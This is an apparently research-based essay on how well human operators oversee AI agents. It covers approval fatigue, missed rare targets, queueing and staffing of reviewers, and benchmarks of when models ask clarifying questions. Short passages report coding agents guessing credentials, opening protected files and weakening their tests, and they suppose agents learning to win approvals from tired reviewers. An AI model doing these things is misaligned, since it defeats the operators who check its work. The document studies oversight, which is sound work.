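Requests to approve an AI's actions are much like security warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier work in which people habitually accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. It adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. For instance, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a file called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and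 an operator could read the whole request without learning what that code does.

### When almost every request is fine

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

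People miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals have the same problem, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it hard to fix.

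*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large change, of about 1.8 standard deviations, in how much evidence people wanted before they would say a target was there. It found no consistent change in how well people could tell targets from everything else, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that people stop looking properly. The true shift in how much evidence people wanted may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

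A made-up example shows why people might do this. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 requests, of which ten are bad. On average, the bad ones look two standard deviations more suspicious to her than the good ones, and she objects to any request above a certain threshold of suspicion. The table compares a threshold halfway between the two averages with one half a standard deviation higher.

| Threshold | Bad requests she approves | Good requests she objects to | Total mistakes |
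|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 1.6 | 157 | 159 |
| Higher | 3.1 | 66 | 69 |

The higher threshold more than halves her mistakes, so it is the sensible choice if all mistakes are equally bad. But if approving a bad request does 100 times as much harm as a needless objection, the higher threshold raises the total harm from 316 to 375. An operator who gets complaints about holding up work, and rarely hears about the bad requests she approved, will probably drift towards the higher threshold.

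Feedback can push people the same way. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that nothing had been there. Without feedback, people who sort things into categories sometimes shift the opposite way and start including milder cases in a category as it gets rarer. An operator who never learns how her approvals turned out could therefore become stricter instead of more lenient.

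There is also evidence for plain inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and concluded that the participants' minds had wandered when they missed rare targets.

This matters for more capable systems because they should make fewer bad requests. Suppose an early system's requests are bad half the time and a later system's are bad 1% of the time, and the operator misses bad requests at the rates in the tool experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, she would approve 35 bad ones from the early system and three from the later one. She is still much better off with the later system, but her approval provides less protection because she catches 70% of the bad requests instead of 93%. If the later system's mistakes are more serious, the three bad requests she approves could do more harm than the earlier 35.

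### Answers that are good enough

Security warnings and baggage searches need only a quick look. Survey questions are closer to the questions a task system would ask about meaning, because people have to think before answering.

In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick described four steps in answering a question carefully: working out what it means, searching memory, combining what comes to mind into a judgement, and matching that judgement to one of the answers on offer. Many people do these steps half-heartedly or skip the middle two, and give an answer that is just good enough. Krosnick called this "satisficing", a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

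Someone who is satisficing might agree with whatever statement they are shown, take the first acceptable option on a list, or give the same rating to ten items in a row. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when questions are difficult, when people struggle with the thinking required, and when they have little motivation.

Long questionnaires seem to encourage less careful answers. In a web survey experiment published in 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people that the questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied where the questions appeared. When questions came later, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and gave more uniform ratings.

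Operators have more reason than survey takers to answer carefully, since the results affect them. But they may also face harder questions. Krosnick's account predicts that people will answer hard questions carelessly, such as a query about a distinction they learned ten minutes ago. An operator who takes the first acceptable option will tend to choose whatever the system listed first.

### Hungry judges

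"Decision fatigue" is the idea that making decisions uses up a mental resource, so that later decisions are worse. Its most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the figure returned to about 65%.

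There are good reasons to doubt that the breaks caused this pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals at the end of the session. His simulations showed that this could account for a good part of the drop in favourable rulings, even if judges didn't get tired.

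Large replications have also found little support for the underlying theory, "ego depletion," which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that decisions and other efforts run down. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found a substantial average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Then 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. A later replication by 36 laboratories, led by Kathleen Vohs and published in 2021, found 0.06.

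These replications remove most of the reason to believe that each decision drains a reserve, although they used short laboratory tasks and so don't prove that people are as sharp after eight hours of questions as after one. People who write about AI agents still use the idea of decision fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* connects it to users who let an agent do everything without asking, because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. But anyone facing hundreds of uninformative prompts has an obvious reason to switch them off, even when they aren't tired.

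The judges also differ from an AI's operators in that their easy answer is to say no and leave the prisoner where he is, while an operator in the middle of a job usually finds it easier to say yes. Even if the parole result were sound, it would show only that tired people pick the easy answer, and whether that answer is safe depends on the question.

### People who check AI systems

Studies of people who supervise AI agents are recent and mostly small. In one of the more informative ones, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what its task required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that she was travelling.

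One group had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40% of the seven extra actions, even though they made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each. The session was far too short for much fatigue to build up.

Some of the approvals were probably sincere. Eighty-eight percent of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is an extra action by Yan's definition but could be welcome. The 35% who let it permanently delete an old timesheet are harder to explain.

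Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but they were less careful, and approved 67% of the extra actions that the assistant asked them about. This suggests that a large number of requests was not the main cause of careless approvals.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see some of the requests they would have refused. But 60% of the extra actions went through in this group even when the automatic refusals are included in the total. Yan also recruited more people for this group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The cause of the difference is unclear, but people who have written rules may feel they have already done the careful part.

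An agent's success can have a similar effect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This user learned to approve the agent's work because it was usually right, much as nurses learn to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong. Both habits are reasonable given past experience, but they fail in unusual cases.

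Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a hidden defect, and sometimes it visibly failed. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They were still checking the code, but they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it, so it isn't clear that more rest would have helped.

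Some people redo the AI's work instead of just reviewing it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading all the tests themselves. An operator who does this gives careful answers, but each query takes her as long as doing the job herself.

### Which effects apply to an AI's questions

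Permission requests are the worst case because they look alike, come often, and are nearly all fine. Learned distrust, habituation and the difficulty of spotting rare targets could therefore all affect the answers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both build agents, identify "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve actions without scrutiny.

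Some of these effects should be weaker for questions about meaning. An operator has no usual answer to give by reflex when asked what counts as an "old" report. The question also identifies the problem, so she doesn't have to search for it as a baggage screener would. If each question is different, she shouldn't habituate much to the wording, although she may still get used to the look of the box the questions appear in.

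But these questions take more thought, which makes satisficing more likely. Learned distrust applies to them just as much, because it depends only on how often the questions turn out to matter. After a long series of varied, intelligent questions about wind patterns and elevation that rarely mattered, an operator would learn not to bother with the next one, even if it were about brains.

None of these studies gave people hundreds of varied and difficult questions a day for months, as a very capable task system might. The medical reminders come closest, since they covered dozens of subjects and the clinicians had professional reasons to take them seriously. Even so, the average clinician accepted only about a fifth of them.

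### How a careless "yes" becomes evidence

An ignored alarm does its damage once. A careless answer to a task system can do damage repeatedly, because the system learns from it.

Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that its operator would mind if it deleted a folder, and it asks her. If it assumes that she always answers carefully, a "yes, go ahead" reduces that chance to zero. But suppose she approves 30% of requests without reading them. She would then say yes 30% of the time even if she minded, so her yes should lower the chance only to about 3%. If she approves 90% of requests that way, her yes should lower it only to about 9%, so her answer provides almost no information.

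This operator's errors are all careless yeses, unlike the random errors considered earlier. She never refuses without reading, so a "no" still reflects her judgment. The effect of a careless yes depends on how the question is worded. If the system asks "Shall I keep this folder?", a careless yes protects the folder.

Asking the operator again may not help. If she decides afresh each time whether to read the request, the chance that she minds the action falls from 3% after one approval to about 0.3% after three in a row. If she has stopped reading for the afternoon, the chance stays at 3%. A system that wrongly treats the three answers as independent will underestimate that chance by a factor of ten.

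Multiple-choice questions can mislead a system about its own accuracy. Suppose the first option is always the system's best guess at what the operator wants, and that guess is right 60% of the time. If she picks the first option without thinking 40% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, she will agree with the system 76% of the time, which overstates its accuracy by 16 percentage points.

The system could try to correct for this by estimating how often the operator is careless. But a hundred approvals in a row could come from an operator who is happy with everything or from one who isn't reading. This is a case of a general result proved by Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The time she takes to answer is a clue, although people also answer easy questions quickly.

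*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reaches a similar conclusion about coding tools. It argues that users may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their repeated approval doesn't show that they want the tool to make the same decision for them in future.

Predicting the operator's answers doesn't solve this problem, because a system that learns from her careless approvals will accurately predict more of them. When she checks a sample of the predictions by answering the same questions herself, she will approve those too, and the system will seem to be working. Christiano's proposal has an advantage here because it consults people very rarely, so they would have time to consider each answer.

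A system that gains from approvals could also learn when and how to get them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of tiredness, though this effect may not exist. Outsiders could also exploit tired operators. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

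Careless answers can even make the query rate look manageable. Suppose a system stops asking about a type of action once it predicts at least a 95% chance of approval. Using Laplace's rule of succession, it reaches that point after 18 approvals in a row. A careful operator who objects to one request in ten has a 15% chance of approving the first 18. If she reads only three requests in ten and approves the rest unread, she objects to 3% of all requests, and the chance rises to 58%. Even if she objects to one of the first 18, the system's estimate will eventually settle near 97%, and it will stop asking about a type of action she would refuse one time in ten if she read every request.

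## How many questions can a team of operators answer well?

An organisation that runs task systems has to decide how many people to hire to answer the systems' queries. Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, how many robots one person can supervise, and driverless car companies face it when they staff their remote support centres.

### Machines per person

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can run effectively the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work before it needs attention and how long the person then spends on it:

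fan-out = (working time between questions ÷ time per question) + 1

Suppose an AI agent works for 120 minutes between questions, and each question takes three minutes to answer. The fan-out is 41, because 40 agents can work while the operator answers one. An organisation with 1,000 agents would therefore need 25 operators who are always busy, or 31 who are busy 80% of the time. Each of the 31 would answer about 126 questions in an eight-hour day.

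A more capable system can probably work for longer without help, which raises the fan-out. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times in the formula are linked. They describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might reason by itself for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user ends up worse off. Similarly, if an AI agent works for 240 minutes instead of 120 but its questions are harder and take ten minutes each, the fan-out falls from 41 to 25. The fan-out also falls, from 41 to 21, if the 120-minute agent does the same work twice as fast with the same questions, because it reaches each question in half the time.

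The time per question also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing.

### Why queues grow

A fan-out of 41 depends on the agents taking turns asking questions. In practice, several questions may arrive together and then none for ten minutes, and the operator can't use that idle time to answer later questions in advance.

A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on a question. It assumes that questions arrive at random and that most answers are short but a few are long. If s is the average time per answer and ρ is the share of her time that she is busy, the wait is s·ρ/(1 − ρ). With three-minute answers:

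| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | almost 5 hours |

The wait rises steeply because a busy operator has little spare time to clear the backlog after a burst of questions. The formula assumes that new questions keep coming however long the queue is. Agents that stop work while they wait can't ask anything else, which limits the queue but wastes their time. With 41 such agents, the operator would be busy about 90% of the time, and each question would wait about 14 minutes.

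*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping operators busy no more than 70% of the time would require 35 of them for the 1,000 agents, instead of 31.

Cummings and Mitchell also had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Drones that needed attention spent an average of 35 seconds waiting in a queue and 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. When they added both delays to the time per question in the fan-out formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. The adjusted formula also overcounts queueing delays, since it treats a drone's wait as lost operator time even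 when the operator is busy helping another drone.

An AI that sends a query avoids most of the second delay, because the query alerts the operator. She could still take a long time to notice a problem that the AI should have asked about but didn't.

### When the number of agents grows faster

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. This is a problem even if each agent asks less often. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each asks a question after two hours of work that takes an operator three minutes to answer. A better model lets each agent work for eight hours between questions, so the company finds uses for 1,000 agents. Each agent asks questions about a quarter as often, but the load rises from 2.4 full-time operators to 6.2.

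*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. One reason is that overloaded operators may speed up instead of falling behind. If an operator's answer time drops from three minutes to 30 seconds, her capacity under the fan-out formula rises from 41 agents to 241, whether she has become more efficient or has stopped reading.

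### How asking more can settle less

As a made-up example, suppose a system asks its operator 20 questions a day, five of them important, and she handles 90% of the important ones correctly, or 4.5 a day on average. Now suppose it asks 200 questions a day, eight of them important. At three minutes each, the questions would take ten hours, so she hurries and handles only half of the important ones correctly. That is four a day, fewer than before, although she answers ten times as many questions.

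With 200 questions, she would have to answer more than 56% of the important ones correctly to beat the shorter list. The longer list also leaves four important matters with a wrong answer, compared with an average of half a matter a day on the shorter one. The shorter list omits three important matters, so it is safer only if the system leaves those alone instead of guessing.

### Removing unimportant questions

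The obvious remedy is to drop the least important questions, and hospitals have tried this with warnings about dangerous drug combinations. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues report a randomised trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times, in random order, to software that warned doctors only about high-risk combinations. Doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. But four of the nine units had no drug-combination warnings before the trial, so the switch gave their doctors more warnings. The 12% drop therefore combines the effects of adding good warnings and removing poor ones.

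Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a cleaner but non-randomised case, in which a Baltimore hospital turned off its "intermediate" drug interaction warnings and kept the "severe" ones. Among orders that triggered a single warning, interaction warnings fell from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

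This apparent improvement in attention may not be real. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of the severe warnings and 1.5% of the others, the average before the change would also have been about 2.1%. They didn't pay more attention to other kinds of warning, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21% to 18%. The number of interaction warnings they accepted fell from 398 to 175, so the hospital may have lost some useful warnings along with the useless ones.

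*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes another hospital system that removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, with no significant change in what doctors prescribed. So removing unimportant questions saves time, but there is little evidence that it makes people answer the remaining ones much more carefully.

Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the Dutch researchers also published one list of drug combinations that need an alert and another of combinations that don't, so these hospitals didn't rely on the software to rate its own warnings. The lists work because the same drug pairs keep recurring. A task system that takes on new kinds of work would have to rank many questions that nobody has seen before, and if it drops an important one, no operator will see it.

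### Ranking the questions that remain

A system could instead keep all its questions and mark the important ones. This is less dangerous than dropping questions, because an operator can still find an important question that the system failed to mark.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed the warnings differently according to severity, and its doctors complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other. Doctors at the first hospital complied with all of the most severe warnings, but the software used "hard stops" for these, so the 100% doesn't show that they were paying attention. The figures for moderately severe warnings, also 29% and 10%, are better evidence, though the hospitals may have differed in other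 ways.

A label doesn't help if it is usually wrong. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings labelled "very severe". One combination of blood thinners caused half of these warnings, and the software ignored relevant facts about individual patients. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so the doctors were probably right most of the time.

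The strongest evidence for machine ranking comes from breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. An AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot cancers. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and gave no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

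The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking and how much from the help with reading. The AI also had an easier job than a task system's filter. At least one person read every scan, so a patient whose scan was ranked too low missed only the second reading. Doctors could also find out within two years which cancers the screening had missed, and few operators will get such reliable information about the questions a system ranked too low.

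*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 jobs. The most likely explanation is that the second agent was better at identifying its own doubtful work.

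### Batches and defaults

Before answering a question, the operator has to work out what it is about. Suppose this takes two of the three minutes. Twenty separate questions then take an hour, but four batches of five, each about a single job, take 28 minutes. The real saving is unknown. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long people take to reorient, but they couldn't separate that from the rest of the time spent on each drone.

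Batching questions may also encourage people to dismiss them all at once. At the Baltimore hospital, most of the warnings about an order appeared on one screen, with one button to override them all. According to Knight and colleagues' figures, before the change staff cancelled 5.8% of orders that triggered one warning but only 4.2% of orders that triggered several. The mix of warnings differed, so this isn't a fair test, but it seems wise to require a separate answer to each question in a batch.

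To batch questions safely, a system has to identify which ones can wait. That depends on their urgency, which may be easier to judge than their importance. A question about a file that the system won't touch until tomorrow can wait until this afternoon, however important the file is.

A system can also follow a default while it waits. One version of the drone software armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% after Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting times, because operators sometimes failed to notice problems.

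This default is particularly bad with a queue. If an operator is busy 80% of the time, takes three minutes per request and works through them in order, about 77% of actions will go ahead before she looks at them. The system therefore needs a good ranking to identify harmless actions before it asks anything. Leaving things as they are by default requires much less knowledge, because the system only has to recognise the cases where delay does damage, such as a backup that fails unless somebody frees up space tonight.

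### More operators

Hiring more operators requires no ranking, and if they share a queue, it helps more than the fan-out formula suggests. With one operator who is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 12 minutes. With five equally busy operators sharing a queue, it is about 100 seconds. All five are often busy when a question arrives, but one of them usually finishes soon.

But an operator who doesn't know the job has to read more before she can answer. If sharing the queue raises the time per question from three minutes to four, the five operators can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as questions keep arriving at the same rate. Adding operators also doesn't change the proportion of pointless questions, so each operator still has the same reason to stop taking questions seriously.

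Limits on continuous work make staffing more expensive. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods. If operators could answer questions for only 20 minutes in every hour, an organisation would need three times as many, unless they had other work in between.

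### Planted test questions

An organisation can test whether its operators are paying attention. Many airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record how often screeners spot them. A task system could likewise include test requests that the operator ought to refuse, and not carry them out even if she approves them.

The tests may also improve attention by making bad requests less rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulated surveillance job in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and a smaller share when threats appeared more often.

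Fake requests have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some of the fake threat images airports insert into X-ray scans look artificial, which could undermine the test. An operator who learned to recognise fake requests could score 100% on them while approving every real request without reading it.

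The system doesn't need to rank its questions for this, but somebody has to write test requests that resemble the important ones, so the tests can't measure how well operators would notice a danger that nobody has thought of. A precise estimate also requires a fair number of test requests. If an operator refuses ten of 20, her true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If she refuses 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but answering 100 requests at three minutes each would take her five hours.

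Spread over a few weeks, the tests are a reasonable amount of work for a figure that staffing formulas leave out. An organisation could run them at 20, 50, 100 and 200 questions a day, and stop adding questions when its operators begin to settle fewer important matters correctly.

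## Do more capable language models ask at the right moments?

Whether operators can keep up depends partly on how well a system judges when to ask. It has to notice when information is missing, choose a question that would supply it, and otherwise not ask. Researchers have tested language models on all three abilities, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another.

### Working out the task without asking

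An early test measured how well models performed without asking questions. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues gave models and people sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labeled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor place. As with the tank photographs, the first examples fit both rules.

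When the instructions stated the rule, people were almost perfect, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. When the rule had to be worked out from up to 20 examples, a similar model, text-davinci-002, did better than people, though some of them may have been tired or distracted. Only large models also trained on human feedback did this well. A large model not trained on human feedback caught up after training on just 272 ambiguous examples, while training on unambiguous ones didn't help.

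These results suggest that more capable models can resolve some ambiguities without asking the operator. But even the best models did much worse than an ideal reasoner, which gets every answer right once the examples determine the rule. Until then, even an ideal reasoner can only guess, and the test gave models no way to ask.

### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) directly tests whether models choose the right question. Each puzzle is missing one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would make the puzzle solvable. An easy example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" The harder puzzles involve chains of logical rules or plans for stacking blocks, with about 40 possible questions on average. The table shows how often an older and a newer model from each of two developers chose correctly.

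| Model | School maths | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 72% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 85% | 37% | 47% |

The newer models, which reason at length before they answer, did much better, but they still chose the wrong question at least half the time on the harder puzzles. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep solved more than 90% of those puzzles. If a job lacked three facts and a model had an independent 50% chance of asking the right question each time, it would get all three right one time in eight.

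Accuracy also fell for most of the models as useful questions became rarer among the options. This could be a problem for more capable systems, which have more possible questions to choose from.

To test whether models chose the wrong questions because they couldn't solve the puzzles at all, Li and colleagues looked only at puzzles for which a model could solve at least one completed version. This hardly changed the results on the logic puzzles, but it was a weak test there. The answer to a completed logic puzzle is true or false, so a model can often pass by guessing, and the filter removed none of GPT-4o's 1,150 puzzles. The planning puzzles are better evidence. GPT-4o chose the right question for only 33% of those it could solve, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for 54%.

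In another experiment, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete puzzles and told models to answer "not sure" if something was missing. About 42% of the planning puzzles were incomplete, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" 0.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. Noticing that a puzzle was incomplete correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.29) with identifying what it lacked.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely respond to one with a clarifying question. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, for up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

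### Two generations on the same software tasks

The most useful comparison for query rates is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each of 500 real problem reports from software projects. The models received either the full report or the vague one, and could question a simulated user who had the full report. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a vague report ("missed") and how often it asked about a full one ("needless").

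| What the instructions said about asking | Sonnet 3.5 missed | Sonnet 3.5 needless | Sonnet 4 missed | Sonnet 4 needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can ask if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% | 44% | 8% |
| Check carefully that you have everything you need | 9% | 24% | 42% | 10% |
| Asking is critical to success | 10% | 36% | 18% | 3% |

The newer model, Sonnet 4, asked more often than the older one under the mildest instructions but less often under the strongest, mainly because it stopped asking needless questions. The test therefore doesn't settle whether a more capable model asks more questions, but at its best Sonnet 4 was slightly better at telling the two kinds of report apart (89% correct, compared with 84%).

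That small improvement can make a big difference to an operator, because most real tasks may have nothing important missing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are missing something important. With the instructions that suited it best, Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 307 tasks, and 70% of those questions would be needless. Sonnet 4 would ask about 109, and only 25% would be needless. An operator would have much less reason to start ignoring Sonnet 4's questions, although it would fail to ask about 18 of the 100 incomplete tasks, compared with nine for Sonnet 3.5.

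Skill at programming doesn't guarantee that a model will ask at the right moments. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder does about as well as Sonnet 4 on the standard version of these tasks, but it never asked a question under any of the three instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B asked too often under the strongest instructions, with questions about 94% of the vague reports and 93% of the full ones.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required every model to ask questions, to measure how much asking helped. Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 54%. The two Sonnet models asked similar numbers of questions, about four per task, so Sonnet 4 seems to have used the answers better. Both read the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked six questions per task and learned only slightly more.

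The vague reports leave out more than real users' vague reports usually do, so the gaps may have been unusually easy to notice. The test also counted only questions a model asked in its first three turns.

### Long jobs with something missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on longer jobs. They took jobs that agents could usually do, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran agents on the edited versions to see whether the deletion mattered. They then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. "Success" in the table means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

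| Model | Tool-use jobs: how often it asked | Success without and with asking | Software jobs: how often it asked | Success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

On the software jobs, these models ranged from almost always asking to never asking, even though they came out at about the same time. Their developers' training choices probably explain more of this variation than differences in capability do.

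GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of the tool-use jobs, although agents could reliably work out the missing information in a fifth of them. It gained about as much from asking as Opus 4.5 but asked roughly twice as many questions. On the software jobs, Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing from asking, but it had the highest score without help. It still fell short of its 96% success rate on the original jobs, so there was probably something useful left to ask.

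Operators can influence the query rate with a sentence or two of instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as a busy executive, and 266 when they described a supervisor who was sitting with it and waiting to answer. The first 124 questions raised its score for partial progress by 16.7 percentage points, and the extra 142 raised it by another 8.9. Each extra question added less than half as much on average, which suggests that the model had some idea of which questions mattered most.

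Clarification also loses value as a job progresses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes an experiment that gave agents missing information at fixed points in a job. If the goal was unclear, explaining it after the first 10% of the work barely helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which file to use, helped until about halfway. After that, clarification of any kind left agents worse off than if they had never asked. An agent that keeps working while its question sits in a queue could therefore get a correct answer too late for it to help.

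An agent can't always ask everything at the start, because some gaps in the information appear only once work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on such gaps in software and database tasks. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some agents were confident in a false belief and didn't notice a gap. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made errors, or asked questions too broad to be useful.

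An agent that doesn't ask may also try to get around the obstacle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes 19,371 recorded runs of coding agents facing deliberate faults and access restrictions. In some runs, the agents tried to guess passwords or other credentials, open protected files, or weaken the tests meant to check their work.

### Why training can discourage questions

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between possible replies. The person choosing usually sees only the next reply, so a complete answer can look more helpful than a clarifying question, even if it misinterprets the request. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests this may be why models rarely ask.

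They instead judge a question by the replies it leads to. Several simulated users make the same request but mean different things by it. For example, two users might ask about "football" with different sports in mind. Each user answers the model's question, the model replies, and the question gets credit for every user who receives the answer they wanted.

The experiment used small models that the researchers had already trained to ask a question every time. The score, out of 100, measures how well the final answers matched what the different users wanted.

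| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

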